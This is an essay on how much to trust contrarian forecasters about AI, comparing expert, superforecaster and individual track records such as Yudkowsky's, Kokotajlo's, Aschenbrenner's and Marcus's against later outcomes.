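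Garfinkel argued that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky's estimates more than to those of any other intelligent person who had thought about the subject for a long time. He listed some of Yudkowsky's predictions and arguments, going back to a 1999 warning about nanotechnology, that he thought showed a habit of dramatic overconfidence. He also said Yudkowsky hadn't publicly taken this mixed record into account. Garfinkel still recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments, and he noted that Yudkowsky had never asked anyone to defer to him.

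Critics complained that Garfinkel had selected the examples to make Yudkowsky look bad. Garfinkel had already called them "cherry-picked" in a heading and warned that a fuller survey would look better for Yudkowsky. He thought the method was fair because Yudkowsky was already highly respected and often drew attention to his own successes. In a later comment, he explained that he had used the first examples that came to mind and regretted not saying so in the post. He also conceded that he had done too little to defend his overall claim about how much people should defer.

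A list like this can show that someone has sometimes been badly overconfident, but like a list of famous hits, it can't show how often.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to the selection, and he also argued that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He wrote that many people with cleaner records had never made a large claim, often because they hadn't had the early insights themselves. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident. But he thought the main benefit of deferring to someone was learning which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky had done better at this than almost anyone. He also pointed out that many effective altruists had moved towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade.

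Garfinkel replied that Ngo was answering a different question, because someone can be unusually innovative without giving unusually reliable probabilities. The first person to take a theory seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it's true. Pioneers may be attached to their theories, and some are early only because they believed a theory before there was good evidence for it. All else being equal, Garfinkel would still defer somewhat more to a pioneer, since pioneers have usually thought about the subject the longest.

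He also said that influence shouldn't count as accuracy. He imagined that Yudkowsky had never published anything and that a freak magnetic storm had put the same ideas into his readers' heads. Yudkowsky would then have had no influence, but his opinions would be just as reliable. One commenter objected that choosing to publish something important is itself evidence of good judgment about what matters. That seems right, but it's evidence that Yudkowsky chooses topics well, and only weak evidence that his probabilities are accurate.

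Ngo and Garfinkel could both be right up to this point, but they disagree about whether exact probabilities affect many decisions. Ngo thought they seldom do, and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah disagreed. Shah argued that if AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing extinction from a pandemic matters in only one possible future out of 10,000. He had heard only second-hand that this was Yudkowsky's estimate, and another participant guessed that the real one was about 95%. At 95%, pandemic work would still matter in only one future in 20, compared with one in two at 50%. A funder dividing money between the two dangers would need to know which estimate was closer to the truth.

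Ngo proposed correcting for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then giving his whole view of the problem a share of the influence. Suppose a research organisation is valuable only if some of Yudkowsky's main claims are right. Ngo imagined that Yudkowsky gives them 90% and everyone else gives them 10%. Halving Yudkowsky's figure and giving it 30% of the weight produces:

0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%

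The organisation then looks about twice as valuable as it would if the funder ignored Yudkowsky. Ngo thought a factor of two was small compared with the other uncertainties. Shah accepted that dividing resources among different views was reasonable, but thought that giving one view 20% instead of 10% was a large change.

Ngo's correction is a form of recalibration, but his factor of two is a guess. The contrarian's 60% had to be divided by four, which we know only from a complete record of 20 calls. A funder choosing between AI and pandemics needs such a number, though a researcher choosing a topic can manage without one.

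### When to trust your own judgment

This exchange reflects an older argument about how far people should trust their own reasoning when others disagree. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), by the biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis, argues that in nearly all cases we should believe whatever the balance of expert opinion supports, and give our own view no more weight than that of any other equally capable person.

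His best argument uses two people, Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees. Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak, Beatrice is only 40% sure, and they still disagree after hearing each other's reasons. An outsider who knew only this would say 60%, because they would have no reason to favour either person. Adam should say 60% too, because he is no more likely than Beatrice to have made the mistake. If he gives extra weight to his own reasons, he counts them twice, since they already produced his 80%. Ngo's own *Epistemic modesty* (2017) made very similar points, although by 2022 he had become a critic of the idea.

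In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky answers that people usually know more about themselves than this. They may have studied common errors in reasoning, practised avoiding them and seen how their past judgments turned out. He thinks modesty requires them to ignore such evidence because a crank could make the same claims. By that logic, he says, you should now think there is about a one-in-three chance you are asleep, since dreamers also tend to believe they are awake.

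Yudkowsky also argues that institutions sometimes have poor incentives, so a good idea can go unused even when many experts know about it. One of his examples is the Bank of Japan's monetary policy, which he thought an outsider could improve on. *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot* agrees that we should consider such cases one by one, but finds the point fairly obvious. Yudkowsky does defer to particular people. He once spent about two months writing a lesson that Anna Salamon had advised him to improvise and test immediately. The lesson failed, and afterwards he hesitated to disagree with her once she had heard his reasons.

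Lewis accepts that experts can be biased, but asks people who dismiss them, "How are you better?" Political bias among economists, for example, is no reason to trust an amateur who may be just as biased and knows less. The *Book Review* of *Inadequate Equilibria* on the blog Bayesian Investor similarly calls for decent evidence that anyone claiming to have found such a failure is above average. Lewis looked at people with a reputation for being right when the experts were wrong. He thought their bold guesses came true more often than chance would predict but less than half the time, like those of the contrarian in the running example. He advises such people to investigate their ideas further but to rely on the consensus until they have more evidence.

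Yudkowsky makes the stronger argument about what thinkers should believe, provided they have good evidence about their own reasoning. But a listener is like the outsider who hears only "80%" and "40%". The listener can't observe how carefully a thinker reasons, and has to judge from the thinker's arguments and past results. Modesty is therefore better advice for listeners than for thinkers.

Lewis also saw that if everyone only deferred to others, nobody would discover anything. He suggests keeping two probabilities, one based on your own reading of the evidence and another that also allows for what others think. Commenters on his essay call these "impressions" and "beliefs". Lewis thinks people should usually publish their impressions, because averaging beliefs can count the same opinion several times.

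This matters when we score contrarians because, as Ngo warned, someone who reports impressions may look less well calibrated than an equally good reasoner who reports beliefs. If the contrarian's 60% was an impression, their belief may have been much closer to 15%. A listener can find out by asking for both numbers.

### What to take from an original thinker

Suppose a contrarian says there is a 60% chance of an influenza pandemic next year, because farms in some region keep pigs and poultry close together. A listener can take several things from this claim, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

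The hypothesis itself is only that the next pandemic could start on those farms. It deserves to be taken seriously if the listener finds that it's possible and that few people have looked into it. The contrarian's past mistakes hardly matter, except as a reason to spend an afternoon on it rather than a year.

A pig infected with both a bird virus and a human virus can produce a new one that combines their genes. Virologists can test this mechanism in a laboratory, and once they have confirmed it, nobody needs to rely on the contrarian. Lewis describes a useful bet for when a listener can't follow the evidence. The contrarian and a sceptic hire an expert to read the argument. The sceptic pays the fee if the expert's opinion moves substantially towards the contrarian's, and otherwise the contrarian pays.

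The contrarian may also name a warning sign, such as infections in people who have had no contact with animals. To judge what the sign implies, the listener needs to know how often it appears before pandemics and how often it appears in other years. Suppose pandemics begin in 3% of years, and the sign appears before 60% of them and in 5% of other years. Seeing it would raise the probability of a pandemic to about 27%. If it appeared in 30% of other years, the probability would rise only to about 6%. The contrarian should define the sign in advance, because almost any outbreak can look like a warning afterwards.

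Trusting the 60% estimate requires the most evidence about the contrarian personally, in the form of a complete record of dated forecasts on similar questions. Few original thinkers have one. Without it, the listener should start from the consensus or the base rate and move away from it only as far as the mechanism and the warning signs justify.

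## How well has the consensus forecast AI?

Starting from the consensus makes sense only if the consensus is reasonably accurate. For AI, the best evidence comes from two projects run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock. In both, experts and superforecasters gave probabilities on clearly defined questions before anyone knew the answers.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

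The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 169 people, some superforecasters and the rest specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, ranging from the price of hydrogen in 2024 to the risk of human extinction by 2100, and the institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, also from the institute, scores the forecasts on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

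Four of these asked how well AI would do on hard tests. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of exam questions from many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. The fourth was the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

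| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off on every test. The experts' forecast for the Olympiad was close to Paul Christiano's 8%, which was lower than Eliezer Yudkowsky's forecast.

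If the four questions had been unrelated, the chance of all four results would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and 1 in 500 by the experts'. A listener using the Bayesian mixture would then raise the experts' weight relative to the superforecasters' by a factor of about 65. But the questions were related, because better language models raised the scores on all four tests. If any advance big enough to win Olympiad gold would also have produced the other three results, the chance of all four would equal the chance of gold, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The experts' relative weight would then rise by a factor of less than 4. The right factor is probably much closer to 4 than to 65.

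The tournament's forecasts of climate technology, unlike its AI forecasts, were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made the experts more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

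Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters didn't beat the simple rules of assuming nothing would change or extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it still didn't beat extending the trend.

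Anyone scoring a contrarian on AI should compare their forecasts with a simple trend forecast as well as the consensus. A contrarian who did better than the superforecasters may have had real insight, or may only have extended the existing trend.

### Does short-run accuracy show whom to trust about long-run risk?

The institute tested whether the best near-term forecasters viewed the risks of the coming century differently from other participants. It divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' risk estimates. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

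In a structured debate that the Forecasting Research Institute organised, the side worried about AI put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical side put it at 0.12%. The tournament didn't show that either side forecasts better, so its results don't help a reader choose between these estimates by track record.

Waiting won't do much to show which group is right either. If the century ends without such a catastrophe, the sceptics will have given that outcome a probability of 99.88% and the worried group 80%, so the sceptics' weight relative to the other group's will grow by a factor of only 1.25. If one happens, there may be no survivors to update the weights.

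Forecasting skill may still help with long-range questions, even though the correlation is near zero. There were only 38 questions, many about events that nearly everyone thought unlikely, so each person's accuracy score is very noisy, and noise pulls any correlation towards zero. The resolved questions also ranged from bioweapons to carbon capture, and the ones about AI are too few and too closely linked to be much use on their own.

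In the tournament, domain experts came closer on AI than superforecasters did. All the worried participants in the debate were domain experts, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. But people can be right that language models will soon pass difficult exams and still be wrong about whether AI will escape human control, so the tournament results don't show that the worried side is right about the risk. Faster progress does leave less time to make AI safe, which is a reason for somewhat more concern, but we can't tell how much more from these results.

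The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The experts' weight relative to the superforecasters' will grow ninefold if he does and fall by about 8% if he doesn't. The institute also plans to check whether people's accuracy over five to eight years predicts their views on long-run risk better than their short-run accuracy does.

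### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's second project began in June 2025 and asks the same people for new forecasts about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its first three surveys. The panel included 339 experts (76 computer scientists, 76 people from AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists), 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Experts typically spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the institute offers prizes for accuracy based on proper scoring rules.

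People who care about a subject are more likely to answer surveys about it. About 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. Employees of leading AI laboratories were underrepresented. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the makeup of the invited group, and the main results hardly changed.

The experts on the panel disagreed widely, which the median alone doesn't show. About half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The median forecast that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 was 60%, but a quarter of the experts said 81% or more and another quarter said 30% or less. A forecaster who said 85% would have been far from the median but close to some experts on the panel.

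The panel has no published overall accuracy score yet. However, AI has already passed or nearly reached several of its forecasts:

| Measure | Median expert's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
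| Longest software task AI completes with 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

FrontierMath contains problems that might take a doctoral student days. The 94% comes from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which compares forecasts with outcomes. Benjamin Todd, a member of the panel, had forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which he says was more optimistic than most. The third row measures the length of a task by the time a human expert would need, a measure from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. When the panel made that forecast, the record was 1.5 hours, and it doubled before the survey closed.

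The coding result slightly overstates the surprise. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* explains that, when the panel answered, the four leading models had each solved only one of 15 problems, but together they had solved three. The new model, GPT-5.2, solved five. The best single score therefore rose from 7% to 33%, while the share of problems that at least one model could solve rose only from 20% to 33%.

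Todd says a big reason his earlier forecasts were too slow was that progress had sped up in 2024 and it wasn't clear whether that would last. Many of his forecasts were about halfway between the old trend and the faster one, and the faster one continued. If other panel members also forecast a pace between the two trends, their misses on both mathematics and coding came from the same mistaken judgment.

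Forecasters who already expected rapid progress did not make this error in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey run by the website AI Digest, whose respondents tended to be junior, to expect powerful AI fairly soon and to think a catastrophe likely. The respondents were about right on benchmarks overall, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, but too optimistic on one coding test, predicting 88% when the best score was 81%. A writer for Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, answered the same survey and also predicted somewhat too high on benchmarks. Underestimates of progress came mainly from broader groups of experts and superforecasters, so a forecaster's record against "the consensus" depends on which group the evaluator treats as the consensus.

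### The Millennium Prize forecast

The Millennium Prize problems are seven mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Only one had been solved when the panel considered them in the summer of 2025. The median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve another by the end of 2030, and the superforecasters' median was almost identical.

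In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In November, mathematicians had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also with AI's help. The panel had expected a much longer wait, but AI researchers in earlier surveys had missed by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, who put such a solution 27 years away, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. Todd reports that over 1,000 researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054.

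The panel's official question may take years to resolve, and could resolve as "no". It requires the Clay Institute to report the solution, which the institute won't do until at least two years after publication in a suitable outlet and until mathematicians generally accept the proof. The one earlier solution, to the Poincaré conjecture, waited seven years for this recognition. A similar delay for Navier–Stokes would last until about 2033. If the question resolved as "no" because of the delay, the panel's 20% forecast would receive a Brier penalty of 0.04 instead of 0.64, where lower is better.

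These rules make the forecasts hard to judge. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he says he went so low for 2027 because the two-year wait made a "yes" nearly impossible. Todd gave 7% for the end of 2027 and now calls that "woefully off", although the official answer will almost certainly be "no".

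We can roughly estimate how surprised the panel should have been. With a two-year wait, a solution had to appear by the end of 2028 to count by the end of 2030. If the 20% is spread evenly over that period, the chance of a solution by September 2026 was about 6 or 7%. A well-calibrated forecaster would see an event that unlikely in about one of every 15 such cases, so it isn't extraordinary by itself.

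Mayland's higher figure came mostly from a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to decide whether this was a serious estimate or publicity, and he gave it a lot of weight. The timing was about right, though a rival company solved the problem first. Some of the other forecasters may never have seen the statement, in which case they differed from Mayland more in what they had read than in how well they reasoned.

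### How the panel changed its mind

The panel's eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, before the mathematical results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the first question that the Institute repeated, which was how important AI will be by 2040. The scale runs up to 10, with electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Nearly three-quarters of the participants changed their forecasts by no more than one point.

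The superforecasters moved about twice as far, and on one measure they now expect faster progress than the experts do. Their median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success is 2028, while the experts' is 2030. In 2022 they had expected slower progress than the experts on every AI test. Anyone who gave them less weight because of the tournament should check whether they still make the same mistake.

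The survey also asked when most panel members would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. However, these dates assume that it happens before 2100, which both groups gave only an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the experts' median falls in the late 2050s.

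AI researchers surveyed in 2023 put a 50% chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether this shift was a response to real progress or part of an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. The panel's figures don't settle the question. The definitions differ, but the panel's date of 2050 is 24 years away now, as 2047 was in 2023.

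### Benchmarks and effects on society

A forecaster who underestimates AI's test scores may still be right about jobs and economic growth, because companies have to reorganise work around a better model to use it, and regulators or customers may object. Mayland compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. His forecast was well above the panel's on the Millennium problems but well below it on self-driving cars. He expected them to provide 2.2% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the median expert expected 7.3%.

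So far, forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory have missed in both directions. Todd says most of the panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. But most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or total economic output by now, and Todd agrees there hasn't been one. Respondents to AI Digest's survey also underestimated revenue, but overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

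Some well-known predictions put AI's effects on work far too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website that tracks public claims, had settled five predictions by September 2026 and counted four as misses. Two of the misses were predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The only hit was a test result, the Olympiad gold medal. The site chooses the claims that get the most attention, so its hit rate means little, but the difference between tests and work is notable.

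Outside AI, crowds tend to expect too much of technology. A Tel Aviv University study in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences covered about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that the forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but the Israeli science site Hayadan (2026) adds that they were systematically too high for technology and military conflict and too low for elections. The tournament's climate forecasts fit that pattern, but its AI benchmark forecasts were too low. Raising every technology forecast because of the AI benchmark results would probably make many of them worse.

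The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the panel's experts put the chance of a catastrophe involving AI at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The experts were too cautious about benchmarks, but that doesn't justify multiplying these figures by three or four. Recalibration requires a record of similar forecasts, and nobody has one for AI catastrophes. Arguing for a higher number requires explaining how AI could cause a catastrophe, and a score on a mathematics test is only a small part of that argument.

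## How have unorthodox forecasts about AI turned out?

Experts and superforecasters mostly underestimated AI's scores on hard tests. Some people who disagreed with them early did much better, but others made confident predictions about AI that failed. The records of six well-known forecasters show how much the results vary. The six aren't a representative sample, since several are famous because a bold prediction came true or went badly wrong.

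| Forecaster | Forecast and year | Stated probability | Common view at the time | Position in December 2026 | Who graded it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI will overtake radiologists in five to ten years (2016) | None, but "completely obvious" | Many radiologists disagreed | Wrong | A website that tracks forecasts |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Superhuman AI will almost certainly kill everyone (2022) | Close to 100% | Most experts thought this unlikely | Not yet testable | Nobody |
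| Daniel Kokotajlo | A year-by-year story of AI up to 2026 (2021) | None | Few people expected such fast progress | Mostly right about the technology | A reader, then Kokotajlo |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | AI able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027 (2024) | "Strikingly plausible" | Researchers' median date for AI that beats people at every task was 2047 | Undecided | Readers using AI tools |
| Gary Marcus | Larger language models will stop bringing big gains (2022) | None | Much of the field disagreed | Partly right | Marcus, a critic and AI models |
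| Rodney Brooks | Driverless cars and useful robots will come slowly (2018) | None, but "no earlier than" dates | Executives promised driverless cars within a few years | Mostly right | Brooks |

### Two early believers

Geoffrey Hinton began working on neural networks in the 1970s, when most AI researchers thought progress would come from programming computers with explicit rules. Neural networks instead learn from examples by adjusting many numerical weights. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) describes about 30 years of slow progress before neural networks unexpectedly beat other approaches to computer vision. The turning point came in 2012, when Hinton and two of his students won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Today's leading AI systems are all neural networks.

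Hinton was right about the major importance of neural networks when most of his field was wrong, but his success is hard to score because he gave no date or probability. Anyone grading him in 2000 would have seen 25 years of disappointing results, and many other scientists have spent their careers on unpopular methods that never worked. His success is good evidence that he can recognise promising research, but not that he can predict when it will change the world.

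His best-known forecast with a deadline failed. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) would obviously outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. AI Forecast Ledger uses the five-year deadline and counts the forecast as a miss. The ten-year deadline has now passed too, and hospitals still need radiologists.

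Hinton was partly right about the software, since programs can now match radiologists at reading some kinds of scan. But he also made a claim about the profession, and radiologists do more than read scans. They decide which scans a patient needs, compare the results with the patient's history and advise other doctors. A country that had followed his advice in 2016 would now be short of radiologists, who take many years to train.

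Eliezer Yudkowsky's early dates were also wrong. In a 1999 essay, written when he was about 20, he expected nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, by 2010 at the latest, and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* quotes the essay, which also mentions two later dates. He believed that Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of nanotechnology, was suggesting about 2013, and he recalled a graph of shrinking components that pointed to about 2035. In 2001 he predicted that his own small team would build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

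He was also wrong about how AI would develop. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers with some deep insights and little computing power, whose program would rewrite its own code and rapidly become far more intelligent. When Hanson pressed him on the size of the jump, he suggested economic output could plausibly grow by a factor of 10^20 in not much more than a week. Hanson thought computing power and data would matter more. Hanson didn't foresee deep learning either, but AI has developed much more as he expected, through large companies that spend billions of dollars on computing.

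Ben Garfinkel picked these examples to show overconfidence, but Yudkowsky has also been right about something important. More than 20 years ago, he was arguing that AI could become an extraordinarily powerful and dangerous technology. Hardly any scientists took the idea seriously then, but many do now. His forecast about the Olympiad gold medal was also closer than Paul Christiano's.

His forecast that superhuman AI will almost certainly kill everyone can't be scored yet. Nobody has built such an AI, so our survival so far doesn't count against him. He hasn't given a firm date either, although *2025 in AI predictions* records his half-joking remark that five years until the end of humanity would be "a lot of time".

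The most relevant part of his record is probably the 2008 debate. A sudden leap to superhuman AI was a central premise of his early argument, and he recalls that in the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50%. AI has since improved gradually over a long series of systems. That weakens his original argument, yet his estimate has risen to near certainty. He has other reasons, including how little progress he thinks researchers have made on controlling such systems, and listeners have to judge those directly.

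### Two detailed scenarios

In August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a story about how AI might develop in each of the next five years. He gave no probabilities. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he hadn't been confident of every detail and that reality had turned out closer to the story than he expected.

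He predicted growing excitement about chatbots, training runs that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and enough revenue by 2023 to pay for them. He foresaw the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, though he expected them in 2024 and they came in 2022. For 2025 he predicted that developers would gain less by making models bigger than by letting them work for longer, in organised groups, before giving an answer. He called these groups "bureaucracies", and they closely resemble the AI agents that companies now sell. He expected AI assistants to become properly useful in 2026.

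In early 2025, a reader split the story's first three years into 35 claims and graded them.

| Year described | Claims | Entirely correct | Share correct | Wrong | Partly correct or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 78% | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 44% | 5 | 4 |
| All three | 35 | 19 | 54% | 7 | 9 |

Just over half of the claims were entirely correct. The share fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as we would expect when each year of a story builds on the one before. The reader thought that the claims about technology were generally more accurate than those about society, and that Kokotajlo had slightly underestimated how capable AI would become.

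His biggest miss was about propaganda. He expected political groups to use AI so heavily for persuasion and censorship that American liberals and conservatives would use separate technology by 2026. He told Collier that he had basically got this wrong, though he thinks AI's real effect on public opinion is hard to measure. He also expected new factories to ease the shortage of computer chips in 2024, but most of them were late and the shortage got worse.

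Collier suggested that people who expect rapid progress in AI tend to underestimate how long it takes to build physical things. Kokotajlo disagreed. He pointed out that he had correctly predicted no self-driving cars and no AI-driven economic growth by 2026. He also pointed out that he had underestimated chatbot use, expecting only hundreds of millions of regular users when there are more than a billion.

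He was also sometimes right for the wrong reason. He thought companies would produce capable agents by training language models to play games such as Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation. Companies instead trained the models on programming, mathematics and web research. His prediction that agents would arrive in 2025 was still correct, but it is weaker evidence that he understood how AI develops than it would be if he had also been right about the method.

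In April 2025 Kokotajlo and several colleagues published a second scenario, AI 2027. In it, AI takes over the work of programmers in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent (far better than people at almost everything) by the end of that year. The AI Futures Project's assessment of its own forecasts for the first year, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), found that most of the developments the scenario described in general terms were on schedule, but measurable progress was only about 65% as fast as predicted.

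The scenario's accuracy varied a lot between measures. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. The scenario put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real lead was at most two months.

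In 2026 the forecasts have again been more accurate about revenue than about long tasks. The scenario forecast that the leading company would have $55 billion in annualized revenue in 2026. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic had $100 billion combined, so at least one had already reached $50 billion. The scenario's timeline also implied that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take a person about three working weeks, with 80% success. In May, the longest tasks AI could complete at that success rate took a person 3.1 hours. That length would have to double more than five times in under eight months to match the forecast.

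In his June 2024 essay "Situational Awareness", former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called it "strikingly plausible" that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. His main reason was that the computing power used for training was growing about threefold a year and better algorithms were adding a similar gain, for a combined improvement of roughly tenfold a year.

A scorecard from mid-2026 divides Aschenbrenner's essay into eight predictions. It rates three as on track: growth in effective computing power, growth in investment, and AI's ability to outperform college graduates at office work. It rates one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. Investment has grown even faster than he predicted. But predictions that are "on track" haven't come true yet, and the deadline for his central prediction about AI researchers is still 13 months away.

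The scorecard marks Aschenbrenner wrong for predicting that freely available AI models would fall far behind those that companies keep secret. In mid-2026 the best open Chinese models were three to six months behind, and in December the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka put the gap at about three months. The size of the gap matters because Aschenbrenner argued that the United States could gain a lasting advantage by guarding its models closely. One reader objected that the very best models are still secret, which is true. The scorecard's author accepted that the verdict applies more clearly to the prediction as worded than to whether secrecy gives an advantage.

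A forecast's grade can also depend on when it is graded. An assessment in March 2026 called revenue Aschenbrenner's clearest miss, because he had projected $100 billion a year by the middle of 2026 and the most generous estimate was $60 billion. By July, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $100 billion a year. His projection was for a single large company, so a strict grader would still call it a miss, but a lenient one could call it a hit that came a few weeks late.

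AI did much of the work on both scorecards. The March assessment used Anthropic's model Claude to check the essay's claims and Google's Gemini to criticise the results. The mid-2026 scorecard also used Claude, for research and drafting. An AI may judge predictions about AI fairly, but the two scorecards are not fully independent because both relied on Claude.

### Two sceptics

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has criticised neural networks since the 1990s. In March 2022 he argued that making language models bigger would eventually stop producing large improvements. He recalls in Fortune (2025) that the field was "absolutely furious" with him. By the end of 2024, many people in the industry were making a similar argument.

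Marcus was right that model size alone would not be enough, but Kokotajlo had predicted this in 2021. Marcus took it as a sign that language models were approaching their limits, while Kokotajlo expected developers to make further gains by letting models work for longer. Developers did make further gains, and in November 2026 Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing". He also stresses that a very talented mathematician guided the work for months, and that it doesn't mean AGI has arrived.

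The grades for Marcus's yearly predictions depend heavily on who grades them. He made seven for 2024 and considered them all correct, with a possible exception for one late announcement. A critic he had invited to assess them gave him 3.25 out of 7, but allowed that 4 or even 5 might be defensible. Marcus had predicted that there would be seven to ten models as good as GPT-4, which was OpenAI's best model when he made the prediction. The critic counted more than 20 and marked him down. Marcus replied that only about two had existed at the time of his prediction, and that people had been surprised to hear there would be as many as he predicted.

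Marcus and his critic disagreed most sharply over Marcus's prediction of "No massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)". OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 in 2024, but it did announce o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering. The critic considered this a massive advance and marked the prediction false. Marcus replied that he had named GPT-5 as the test when practically everyone expected it. In January 2024, a prediction market had indeed given a 76% chance that GPT-5 would appear by the end of the year. Both men have a point, because Marcus beat the consensus on GPT-5 but missed the more important development of o1 and o3.

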